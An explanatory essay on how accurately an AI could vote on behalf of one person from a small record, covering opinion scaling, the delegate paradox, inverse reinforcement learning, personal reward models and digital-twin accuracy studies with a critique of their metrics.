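The tenant's AI has three answers and needs to predict a fourth. It can do that only if people's opinions are related, so that someone's view of inspections is some guide to their view of cameras. Philip Converse, the political scientist who thought many survey answers were close to random, called this constraint. Marble and Tyler (2021), in *The Structure of Political Choices*, quote his definition of it as the success we would have in predicting a person's further attitudes if we already knew one of them. Three answers may be plenty if constraint is strong, but thirty may be too few if it is weak.

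### Everyone on one line

The simplest model gives each person a position on a single line. In American politics the line usually runs from liberal to conservative. For the tenants, it could run from those who care most about privacy to those who care most about security. The chance that a person says yes to a question is then

P(yes) = Λ(β(x − α)), where Λ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the person's position and α is the question's position, the point at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. β measures how sharply the question divides people on either side of that point. The logistic function, Λ, turns any number into a probability.

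Suppose the question about hallway cameras has α = 0.5 and β = 2. A tenant at x = 1.5, well towards security, says yes with probability 0.88. One at −0.5 says yes with probability 0.12, and one at exactly 0.5 is equally likely to say yes or no. The AI places someone on the line by finding the position that makes their known answers most likely. The tenant's answers on locks and inspections point in opposite directions, so she ends up near the middle, where the model is of very little help in predicting her answer.

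Marble and Tyler hid a random tenth of the answers in several American surveys and voting records, fitted the model to the rest and tested how well it predicted the hidden answers. They also made predictions without the scale, using only the base rate, or how popular each option was.

| Group | Correct with one scale | Gain over the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| US senators, 2005–2007 | nearly 90% | about 20 points |
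| State legislators | about 83% | over 20 points |
| Public, 2012 opinion survey | about 69% | about 7 points |
| Public, asked about real bills | about 71% | about 8 points |

Predicting from the scale instead of the base rate cut errors by about two-thirds for senators, but only by about a fifth for the public. The difference remained when politicians and the public answered the same questions, so easier questions cannot explain it. People who described themselves as clearly liberal or conservative were more predictable than the rest of the public, with a gain of 13 points, but still much less predictable than senators. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise 69% accuracy for an AI that would have scored 62% without knowing anything about the people it speaks for.

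Marble and Tyler tried adding more scales, such as one for economic questions and another for moral ones, up to a total of 25. The extra scales did not help predict the public's hidden answers and soon made the predictions worse, because the model began to fit random noise. Such models can sometimes support more scales. When other researchers applied them to film ratings on Netflix, they could use 30 or more before the same problem appeared. People's taste in films is apparently organised in more ways than their politics.

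Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, in *Decomposing Public Opinion Variation into Ideology, Idiosyncrasy, and Instability*, separated what a scale misses into two parts. They used a survey that put the same 13 policy questions to Americans in January and again in late February 2014, with 513 people answering both times. Their model adds up three things behind each answer:

answer = (position on the scale × weight for this issue) + personal view of this issue + instability

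The personal view is the part of an opinion that stays the same between the two interviews but that the scale does not predict. On average, the scale accounted for 14% of the variation in opinion, personal views for 42%, and instability for 45% (the figures add to 101% because of rounding). Views on immigration and marijuana were among the most stable, but a person's position on the scale barely predicted them.

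If these shares are even roughly right, the tenant's AI could learn the largest stable part of her opinion by asking her about cameras, but could not work it out from her place on a scale. Lauderdale and colleagues found that a second scale raised the share from 14% to 24%, which seems to contradict Marble and Tyler, but Lauderdale's team calculated the share from the same answers to which they had fitted the model. An AI has to predict an answer nobody has given it, so the test with hidden answers is the better guide. Lauderdale and colleagues also expected less prominent issues to show more instability and less of everything else, and hallway cameras in one building are less prominent than the 13 issues they studied, which had been in the news for years.

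*Idiosyncratic Issue Opinion and Political Choice*, a book based on repeated surveys in Britain, similarly concludes that many voters there hold meaningful opinions in combinations that no ideology would predict. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, Mark Brandt of Michigan State University offers one reason: beliefs that tend to go together across a society need not be connected in any one person's mind. Most tenants who oppose inspections may also oppose cameras, even if this tenant has never linked the two.

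### When the closest match is the wrong choice

A scale can mislead even when it measures each person's average correctly. *The Delegate Paradox* (Ahler and Broockman, 2018) gives an example from the California district that Adam Schiff represented in Congress. A 2009 survey asked people there how they would have voted on five bills that came before Congress. These are the answers of the five people in the middle of the district's ideological range, with Schiff's votes and those of an imaginary moderate.

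| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Schiff | Moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay lawsuits | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Children's health insurance | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Economic stimulus | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Clean energy | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Obamacare | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |

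Yes was the liberal answer each time. Every voter gave three or four liberal answers out of five, so a scale puts all of them a little left of centre. But each bill had a majority behind it. A representative who followed the majority every time would vote yes on all five, as Schiff did, and the scale would make that representative look like an extremist. The moderate is much closer to the voters' average position, but only because she voted against most of them on the stimulus. Schiff's votes match 18 of the 25 answers and hers match 17. (The paper gives her agreement as 64%, but the votes in its own table come to 68%.)

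In the delegate paradox, the delegate who best represents voters on the issues can look ideologically further from them than a worse delegate does. *What Would Delegates Do?* argues that the paradox is strong in constituencies that lean left or right but not in evenly divided ones, so it cannot explain why politicians in competitive districts are more extreme than their voters.

That reply limits how well the paradox describes Congress. Ahler and Broockman's experiments are more relevant to an AI that speaks for one person, because they asked individuals which kind of match they wanted. Participants answered 27 policy questions. Two months later, each chose between two invented politicians who had taken positions on four issues apiece. One disagreed with the participant on all four but had a similar overall score, while the other agreed on all four but had a score further away. Of 132 people,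 66.9% preferred the politician who agreed with them. In another version, the researchers placed both politicians on a liberal–conservative line to make clear which was closer, and about 71% still chose the one who shared their answers.

If an AI gave the tenant a score and voted for whatever suited people with that score, it would be acting like the politician most participants rejected. Someone with her record, who strongly favours locks and strongly opposes inspections, gets a middling score, and so does someone who has no strong feelings about either.

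*Moderates* (Fowler, Hill and colleagues, 2023) disputes that the middle of the scale is such a jumble. It uses a model to sort survey respondents into three types: people whose views follow one scale, people with genuine views that don't, and people who answer as if at random. It concludes that one scale accurately describes most Americans' views, and that many people with mixed answers really are centrists.

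Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in a reply also titled *Moderates*, object that most people landed on the scale because the model allowed for more variety there than off it. People on the scale could have any position along it, but everyone with genuine views off the scale had the same probability of saying yes to each question. If that group fitted people who were liberal on economics and conservative on social issues, for example, people with the reverse combination might have to be placed elsewhere, often in the middle of the scale.

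This objection seems sound insofar as someone infers views on single issues from an overall score, as the tenant's AI would. Fowler and colleagues accept that a person's earlier answer to a question predicts their next answer to the same question better than their overall ideology does. They claim only that the scale may best summarise the whole set of answers. They also found that their method needs at least 20 answers per person to give reliable estimates, and the tenant has given three.

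### From behaviour to values

An AI could instead try to work out what this particular tenant cares about, without relying on a common scale. If it knew how much she minds being watched and how much she fears burglars, it could apply both to a question she has never heard of. Computer scientists call this approach value learning, and its best-studied form is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program is given a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour with the highest total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward function from the behaviour.

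*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) explains why one would infer people's goals from their behaviour instead of just copying the behaviour. Copying works as long as circumstances stay the same, but to predict what people will do when circumstances change, one needs to know their goals.

The same behaviour can fit many different rewards. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of reward functions under which no other behaviour would do better than the one observed. That set always includes a reward of zero for everything. If the tenant cares about nothing, opposing inspections is as good as anything else she could do, so her record is consistent with total indifference.

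Part of the trouble comes from assuming that people always choose the best option. A common alternative assumes that they usually do, and that their mistakes are more frequent when the options are close. In this noisy-choice model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a) = e^(V(a)/λ) / Σ e^(V(b)/λ)

V(a) is the value of option a, the sum runs over every available option b, and λ sets the amount of noise. With only two options, yes and no, the formula reduces to

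P(yes) = Λ((V(yes) − V(no)) / λ)

This is the same logistic curve as before, except that it uses a difference in value where the scale model used a distance. If yes is worth one unit more than no and λ is 1, she says yes 73% of the time. If λ is 0.5, she says yes 88% of the time.

A lopsided voting record doesn't fit indifference, since someone who valued every option equally would choose at random. But a tenant's choices depend only on the ratio between how strongly she values the options and how erratically she chooses. If she cared twice as much and were twice as erratic, she would show the same voting pattern. An AI that has seen her vote consistently against inspections therefore can't tell whether she feels strongly or has a milder preference that she follows reliably, which is a good reason for it not to tell the neighbours that she feels strongly.

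Cao and colleagues showed how much else stays open when choices have consequences. Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely a person is to take each action in each situation. Choose any numbers v for how good it is to be in each situation, and this reward function will produce exactly that behaviour:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the situation that follows)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s, and γ is the weight the person gives to the future. Any v will do, so there are infinitely many such rewards. For example, with three situations and two options (yes or no) in each, there are six rewards to find. The chance of a no follows from the chance of a yes, so the observer sees only three independent numbers, and three of the six unknowns remain free.

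In the tenant's case, this is the difference between disliking something and disliking what it leads to. She may oppose inspections because she can't bear a stranger in her flat. Or she may not mind the visit but keep a cat that the lease forbids and expect to lose her home if the landlord finds it. Either reason would make her vote against every proposal to inspect the flats. But the two reasons would lead to different votes on hallway cameras, which would record her coming and going but not a cat that stays indoors.

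Varied evidence can settle such cases. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can recover a person's reward, except for a constant added to everything, if the observer sees that person act in sufficiently different environments or with two different weights on the future. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh had worked on the same problem in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). If the tenants' association proposed its own inspections and promised to report nothing to the landlord, the tenant's vote would help show whether she was trying to protect her cat or keep her privacy.

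This is encouraging, but the proof assumes exact knowledge of how often she would choose each option in each environment. That takes many observations, and she has answered each question only once. The proof also assumes that the observer has the right formula for how values turn into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the real relationship between human preferences and behaviour is practically impossible to capture in a simple model. For example, the usual formulas can be wrong because people may not discount the future by a steady factor for each year of delay. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines this problem. Even with the right formula, a learning method can at best find some reward that would have led to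 the observed behaviour.

### Values or mistakes?

Seeing the tenant in more situations would not cure a further problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, start from the fact that people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They forget, plan badly and let irrelevant numbers affect what they will pay. An observer therefore has to infer both a reward R and what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, p, which contains all of a person's good sense and bad habits and turns the reward into behaviour:

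p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward, there is provably a planner (a way of turning wants into actions) that would produce that behaviour from that reward. The tenant may value her privacy and vote sensibly, she may want inspections and reliably vote against what she wants, or she may want nothing and vote no from habit. Each explanation fits every vote she has cast or ever will cast.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation, does not rule out the last two explanations, which most people would dismiss as absurd. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out. A programmer can turn "values privacy and votes sensibly" into "values the opposite and votes perversely" just by reversing the reward and the planner, so the two programs are almost the same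 length. An explanation on which her only goal is to do exactly what she does is among the shortest of all.

They also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than these silly ones because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. For example, it has to record that irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and also explain why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

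Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. An AI with this knowledge about the tenant could cast her vote correctly without deciding why she would vote that way, since all the explanations predict the same vote. Their result therefore matters less for an AI that only acts as her delegate, whose difficulty is that it lacks this knowledge. But an AI that tries to correct her mistakes, or to act as a trustee for what she really values, has to separate her values from her errors, and even complete knowledge of her behaviour would not let it do so.

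The patient who always refused injections is an example, since her refusals look the same whether they come from faith or phobia. An AI could ask what she thinks of her fear, but it can use her reply only if it assumes that people describe their values more or less truthfully.

Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions like this normative because they concern what counts as a value or a reasonable choice, which no observation can establish. They don't think this makes the problem hopeless. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, so they must share some normative assumptions, and a programmer could try to find the smallest set that works. Some researchers have built particular biases into the model, such as impatience that fades when both rewards are far away, and estimated them together with the person's preferences. Others start with a planner close to noisy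 choice and adjust it to fit the observed behaviour.

A more technical reply is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but answer that their result holds in any language that can briefly express a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign in front of something. It's hard to see how to design a language that avoids the result without building in the preferred answer, which would be another normative assumption.

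Hardly anyone would dispute the assumption that the tenant doesn't secretly want the opposite of everything she votes for, but other assumptions are easier to dispute. One developer might treat her fear of burglars as an exaggeration, because break-ins are rare, and her dislike of cameras as a value. Another might do the reverse. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people's accounts of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Either assumption will affect the vote, and the tenant's record cannot show that the developer chose wrongly.

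### Learning one person's preferences from a few examples

Engineers who adapt language models to individual users also work with small records. They usually use a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and gives higher scores to the kind people prefer. The standard version applies the noisy-choice formula to everyone's choices together. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) explains that if one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, this model scores the two answers about equally and satisfies neither user.

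Personal reward models score responses separately for each user. As *PerSPL* (2026) explains, a user has to read and compare responses to provide each example, so a new user supplies only a handful. Recent systems differ mainly in what they use to make up for this shortage.

*FaST* (2025) reduces what there is to learn. It first identifies a few features on which responses differ, then uses a short questionnaire to estimate only how much each feature matters to the user:

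score = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Fφ_F

Each φ measures how strongly a response shows a feature, and each λ is the user's personal weight for that feature. For the tenant, the features might be keeping strangers out, being watched, and noise. The AI could then score hallway cameras by adding the weighted values of the first two, which would have opposite signs. Her yes to locks and no to inspections suggest the sign of each weight, but her vote on cameras depends on which weight is larger, and she has never had to choose between the two features. The AI would also have trouble accounting for cost, because none of her answers involve it.

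Other systems also use data from existing users. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorts these users' preferences into clusters and refines the centre of each cluster into a prototype, which serves as a starting assumption about new users who have given little feedback. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) trains a model on many people so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. One of its tests, on summaries of Reddit posts, used 100 or 150 comparisons from each user in the training set and up to 50 from each new user. That counts as little data in this field, but it is many times what the tenant has supplied.

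*PerSPL* adds guesses to a user's small record. It predicts which of many unlabelled responses the user would prefer, then trains on those predictions together with the user's real examples. This is a sensible way to get more out of a small record when the worst outcome is an answer in the wrong tone. An AI representative would need to mark which examples were predictions, so that anyone who later found "supports cameras at the bicycle shed" among the tenant's examples could tell that she never said it.

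*PersRM-R1* (2025) picked the response that suited the user 93.8% and 94.6% of the time on two test sets, compared with 67.8% and 69.2% for one general reward model. It did well even after training on data with a single example per person. One example can reveal a lot if the preference shows up everywhere, as a liking for short sentences does, but an opinion about door locks doesn't carry over to cameras in the same way.

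The usual tests do not measure that kind of leap. *One Adapts to Any* used half of each person's comparisons to predict the other half, and both halves compared Reddit summaries. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) scores models by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the preferred response the higher score. A model gets the same credit whether it scores that response slightly higher or much higher. That difference matters for the tenant's AI, which would say yes with a forecast of either 51% or 99%.

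### Two explanations for three answers

Suppose the AI has too few of the tenant's answers to tell whether she puts security or privacy first. These invented figures give the probability of each known answer in each case.

| | Wants a new lock | Opposes inspections | Supports quiet hours | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security first | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| Privacy first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.504 |

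If her answers are independent given her priority, the chance of all three is the product of their separate chances, and that product is the same whether her priority is security or privacy. Her wish for a lock favours security, her objection to inspections favours privacy equally strongly, and her answer about quiet hours favours neither.

To combine this record with what it believed beforehand, the AI uses Bayes' rule. Let p be its prior, the probability it gave to "security first" before looking at her answers. Afterwards the probability is

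0.504p / (0.504p + 0.504(1 − p)) = p

So her three answers have changed nothing. Now suppose she would say yes to hallway cameras with probability 0.9 if she puts security first and 0.2 if she puts privacy first. The forecast is

0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)

With a prior of 0.8 on security, the forecast is 0.76 and the AI votes yes. With a prior of 0.5, the forecast is 0.55 and the AI votes a hesitant yes. With a prior of 0.2, the forecast is 0.34 and the AI votes no. The tenant and her record are the same in all three cases, so changing the prior is enough to reverse the AI's vote on a question she never answered.

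If the prior comes from a survey of tenants, the forecast is a base rate, however personal it looks. If it comes from a language model's general leanings, the forecast is the model default. P-GenRM's prototypes would be a more refined source, but they too describe other people. A language model won't usually do this calculation explicitly, but it also has to predict the fourth answer from the first three using what it has learned about other people. A neighbour who heard that the AI was "76% sure" would reasonably assume that some of that confidence had to do with her.

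One more answer can help a great deal if it concerns the right question. Suppose an old questionnaire shows whether she wanted cameras at the street door. Someone who puts security first would say yes with probability 0.95, and someone who puts privacy first with probability 0.5, since a camera there films strangers as well as residents. Starting from equal priors, a yes raises the probability of "security first" to

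0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.66

and the forecast for the hallway also becomes about 0.66. A no lowers the probability of "security first" to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.09, and the forecast falls to about 0.26. The same calculation for the other priors gives these forecasts of a yes to hallway cameras.

| Prior on security first | Three answers only | After yes to street door | After no to street door |
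|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

If she said no to the street door, the AI votes no on the hallway from any of these priors. If she said yes, the vote still depends on the prior, because plenty of people who put privacy first would also accept a camera at the street door. The question is therefore useful mainly if she says no, and from equal priors the chance of that is only about 28%. It is still far better than more questions like the one about quiet hours, which both kinds of tenant answer alike, so the AI would learn nothing from them however many it asked. If the AI can reach her at all, it could ask about the hallway itself, though when it should interrupt her is a separate question.

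This assumes that one of the two explanations is right, but the tenant may care about neither security nor privacy as such and simply distrust her landlord. Suppose such a person would want a new lock with probability 0.8, oppose inspections with probability 0.9 and support quiet hours with probability 0.7. The product is again 0.504, so this explanation fits her record just as well as the other two.

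Her vote would then depend on who keeps the footage. Suppose that under the third explanation she would accept the cameras with probability 0.1 if the landlord keeps it and 0.8 if the tenants' association does, and that the other two explanations are unchanged. With equal priors on all three, the forecast is 0.40 in the first case and 0.63 in the second. Before the third explanation was added, it was 0.55 in both. If the landlord is to keep the footage, adding that explanation changes the AI's vote from yes to no, although the tenant has still said nothing about cameras. The street-door question would help less here, unless it also specified who would be watching.

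## How accurately do language models answer for particular people?

In the main tests of digital twins, language models had hours of interviews or hundreds of survey answers from each person. The tenant's AI has only three remarks, so the results show what an AI might do for her with a far better record.

### Building a twin and testing it

Most developers build a twin by putting a person's record into the prompt, the text a language model receives before it responds, along with an instruction to answer as that person would. Every twin uses the same model with a different record. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this for 1,052 Americans in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. An AI interviewer talked to each person for two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project and adding follow-up questions. The script ran from "Tell me the story of your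 life" to views on race and policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, and the model received the person's full transcript each time it answered a question.

A survey can replace the interview. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and much else, which took each person nearly two and a half hours over four rounds. A developer can paste the questions and answers into the model's prompt, have a model summarise them first, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on people's answers. Toubia and colleagues tried more than a dozen approaches, including these three, and the best was only about four percentage points more accurate than the worst.

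To test a twin, researchers hide some of the person's answers from it, ask it those questions and compare its answers with the person's. Park and colleagues used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, and counted a prediction as right only if the twin picked the same option as the person. The twins were right 69% of the time. When the participants answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answers as before 81% of the time.

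Toubia and colleagues hid 88 questions, most of them from classic experiments on errors of judgment and from a task in which people said whether they would buy products at given prices. Their twins scored 72%, and the participants scored 82% when they answered the questions again.

### What the scores leave out

A twin can reach high raw accuracy from the base rate alone. Suppose nine out of ten tenants want hallway cameras and one doesn't. A set of twins that answers yes for everybody is 90% accurate without using any information about individual tenants. A second set that answers no for the objector and, wrongly, for one supporter is also 90% accurate, even though it correctly identifies the one tenant who disagrees with the majority.

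Researchers often divide the twin's accuracy by how often people agree with themselves:

normalised accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's retest agreement

For *Twin-2K-500* this gives 0.72 / 0.82, or about 0.88. It is reasonable not to blame a twin for its principal's changes of mind, but the division raises every score, even that of random guessing, which goes from 59% to 72% on the same questions. On a scale where random guessing is 0% and the participants' own consistency is 100%, the twins reached only 56%.

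Guessing does this well because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit:

score = 1 − |prediction − answer| / range

On a scale from 1 to 5, a twin that predicts 4 for someone who answers 5 scores 0.75, and a twin that always predicts 3 never scores below 0.5. Park and colleagues gave no partial credit on the General Social Survey, where random guessing would be right 27% of the time. Their 69% is therefore more impressive than the twins' 72%.

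Normalised accuracy can even exceed 100%. Imagine that every tenant has a 90% chance of saying yes to cameras each time somebody asks, whatever she said last time. Her two answers will match with probability

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

A twin that always says yes uses only the base rate, but it is right 90% of the time. Its score is 0.90 / 0.82, or about 1.10, so by this measure it predicts the tenants' answers better than the tenants do themselves.

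A third measure, correlation, shows whether twins can tell people apart. For a single question, researchers line up everyone's answers with the twins' predictions and calculate

r = cov(prediction, answer) / (sd(prediction) × sd(answer))

"Cov" is the covariance, which measures how much predictions and answers rise and fall together across people, and "sd" is the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If higher predictions always go with proportionally higher answers, r is 1, and if the two are unrelated, r is 0. When the twins all give the same answer, the formula is undefined, and researchers count r as 0. In the camera example, the twins that always say yes get 0 and the twins that found the objector get 0.67, although both sets are 90% accurate.

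Correlation also doesn't detect errors that shift every answer in the same direction. Twins' answers could have a correlation of 1 with people's real answers and still all be too close to "no", just as the American politicians could tell districts apart but placed them all too far to the right.

### How much the record adds

Park and colleagues compared their interview twins with twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology. After the division, the interview twins scored 85% and the demographic twins 71%. Twins built from a paragraph participants wrote about themselves did no better, at 70%. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the score fell only to 79%, so about 24 minutes of conversation supplied more than half of the interview's advantage over demographics. In games played for real money, the interview did not significantly reduce the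 twins' errors.

In April 2026 the team revised *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* and renamed it *LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals*. In the revision, interview twins scored 83% and demographic twins 74%, reducing the interview twins' lead from 14 points to nine. Twins built from survey answers scored 82%, and twins built from both interviews and surveys scored 86%. In the first version, survey twins had scored 76% in a test on 100 participants, and the researchers had concluded that interviews work better. The new figures give little reason to prefer interviews to surveys.

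Even a demographic twin has some information about its principal, including her politics. Other researchers have added a twin that receives no information, so its answers are the model default. One such test is *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which gave *Twin-2K-500* participants and their twins 19 new sets of questions. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people every year, and predicted answers from 2023 using earlier ones. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, took 500 people from a similar German panel, hid 183 of each person's answers and supplied up to 766 others. *Synthetic Personalities* also reports the *Funhouse Mirrors* figures alongside its own.

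| Test | No personal information | Demographics only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, September 2025 | 73.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
| Jia and colleagues, May 2026, GPT-5.4 | 47.8% | 50.7% | 53.1% |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann, June 2026, Qwen 3 | 65–66% | 70.6% | 76.2% |

Jia and colleagues counted only exact matches, while the other two tests gave partial credit, so scores can be compared only within a row.

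In the 2025 test, giving the model more than 500 answers from each person raised its score by 1.4 points over giving it none. The gain over its score with demographic information was 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The average correlation was 0.197, which accounts for about 4% of the variation between people (0.197² ≈ 0.04). The twins' answers varied less than the participants' on 154 of 164 measures.

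The full record raised the Dutch twins' scores by about five points, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.6%. It also brought the twins noticeably closer to the overall spread of answers in the sample. But when Jia and colleagues grouped participants by similar answers and then grouped the twins the same way, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common.

The German results are much better. Correlation rose from 0.27 with demographics to 0.50 with the full record in the version shown in the table, and to 0.59 when the model reasoned before answering. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, 78.8%. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German panel contains more information that distinguishes one person from another than the personality and reasoning tests in *Twin-2K-500* do.

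That seems right, but most of the hidden questions were about things like jobs, housing, income and migration. They were chosen at random from the whole panel, and only 3.8% of them, about seven of the 183, concerned attitudes, values or personality. A twin can use the fact that someone rents her home to rule out several answers about mortgages, but it can't infer the tenant's view of cameras as firmly from her view of inspections. A developer who quoted the 78.8% as evidence that an AI can vote for the tenant would be relying mainly on its ability to fill in facts about people's circumstances.

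### The people and questions that twins get wrong

In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, first released in January 2026, Zhang and Ma ran six other models on the *Twin-2K-500* questions. Average accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the 17 tasks they were no higher than random guessing could produce.

The same twins had medium to large correlations on another measure, which compares the pattern of one person's answers across several questions with the pattern of her twin's. But a twin can score well on this measure by answering yes to the questions nearly everyone answers yes to. If all forty tenants care a great deal about the lock and very little about the colour of the stairwell, a twin that gives the average answer to every question will match each tenant's pattern fairly closely, but its answers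 won't show which tenant objects to cameras.

Zhang and Ma also found that the twins' answers tended to be too low for people who gave high answers and too high for people who gave low ones. A model that pulls everyone's answers towards the middle would produce this pattern.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, November 2026) looked for the same problem by separately scoring predictions for people with unusual personalities. The researchers gave models a person's Facebook posts and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as that person. For comparison, the models also answered without the posts, and the researchers drew another set of answers from general population tendencies. The posts did not consistently improve the predictions, and neither did supplying more of them. Models did best for people who were near the middle of a trait. For people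 at the extremes, they often either gave answers close to the middle or did well at one end and badly at the other.

A low average error can hide a model's failure on people who differ from the rest. Suppose that on a trait scored from 1 to 5, eight people in ten score 3, one scores 1 and one scores 5. A model that gives everyone a 3 is off by only 0.4 points on average, even though it can't distinguish the two unusual people from the others. Accuracy at one end of the scale isn't good evidence either, since a model that rates everyone as friendly will be right about friendly people. The study used GPT-4 and other models that are old by late 2026, and Facebook posts are an indirect guide to personality. Newer models with better evidence may do better, but the study's scoring method would still be worth copying.

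Jia and colleagues found a similar result with newer models. Accuracy was highest for people whose answers followed a common pattern, on questions that most people answered alike, and lowest for unusual people on questions that divided respondents. It hardly differed by gender, age or type of household, so an auditor who checked only those groups would wrongly conclude that the twins are equally accurate for everyone.

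Twins also did better on questions with only two or three possible answers. They came closest to the real spread of answers on family, politics, values and religion, and were furthest from it on leisure, personality and social life, where answers depend more on a person's own experience. A vote on cameras has only two options, which helps. But if the building is divided and opinions depend on who walks through the hallway at what hour, the vote otherwise resembles the questions twins answer badly.

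Some errors occur when a model gives its default answer instead of the person's. Toubia and colleagues asked participants whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% refused the vaccine, but only 4% of their digital twins did. In Zhang and Ma's tests, the models they report refused it between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. About 45% of the *Twin-2K-500* participants supported increasing deportations, whereas 74% of the twins opposed it. When the task was to estimate how many African countries belong to the United Nations, nearly all of the twins gave the correct number, 54, regardless of what the people they represented knew.

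On the questions about the vaccine and the African countries, the twins were more rational or better informed than the people they stood for. Broström's ideal surrogate also imagines a patient who knows the facts, but does so as a deliberate choice about which version of the patient should count. The twins were instructed to answer as the participants would, so these differences were errors.

Zhang and Ma also tested whether twins respond to events, using a survey that followed Americans through the Covid-19 pandemic. They added the date, the state of the pandemic or recent news to the prompt. The models usually recognised this information, but it did not consistently make their predictions more accurate. If that holds more widely, the tenant's AI could be told about last week's burglary and still fail to predict how it affected her views.

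### Political choices and medical ones

The Brazilian study by Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo is the closest test so far to the votes that supporters of augmented democracy have in mind. It is also the first chapter of Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (October 2026). Participants saw two policies at a time and chose one, so random guessing would be right half the time. The researchers fine-tuned the models with each pair in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

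LLaMA-2 predicted 77% of the choices by people it had not seen, GPT-3.5 Turbo 70%, and Mistral and Falcon 69% each. An older and much smaller model predicted 51%. The researchers mainly compared the models with what they call the bundle rule, which gives everyone the programme of the candidate on their own side. When participants on the left chose a policy of their candidate, Lula, over one that was not in his programme, the bundle rule predicted it 71% of the time and every language model at least 80%. The models also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two policies from the same programme, which the bundle rule cannot predict.

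Gudiño-Rosero takes this as evidence that the models capture preferences that party lines miss. They probably do, but those preferences need not be specific to each person. The models had trained on other participants' choices among the same 67 policies, so they could learn that some policies are popular with almost everybody. If most people prefer cheap medicines to a new privatisation, a model can predict that choice without any description of the chooser. A rule that always picked the more popular policy would have been harder to beat than the bundle rule. The models also predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates.

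The models' predictions were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The policy ranking from a random 5% of participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's ranking. Adding a model's predictions for another 20% of participants raised this to about 75%.

The thesis covers only models from 2024 or earlier, and none of them were given the person's previous choices between pairs of policies. An AI given thirty such choices, along with the information these models had, might well predict the next one more accurately.

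In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) propose a language model that would predict a patient's treatment choices from the patient's own writings and other personal data. They have not yet tested one, but they cite a similar early prototype, which Starke and colleagues described in *NEJM AI* and which used somewhat different methods. Its average accuracy was up to 70.6%, which its developers call equal to or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of those developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier published doubts that language models could soon overcome the technical problems.

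The 70.6% accuracy is encouraging beside the 68% that relatives averaged in the studies Shalowitz and colleagues combined. But the patients, treatments and scenarios differed, and easier questions could explain a gap of less than three points. As with the relatives' figure, 70.6% means little unless we know how often the same guess for every patient would have been right.

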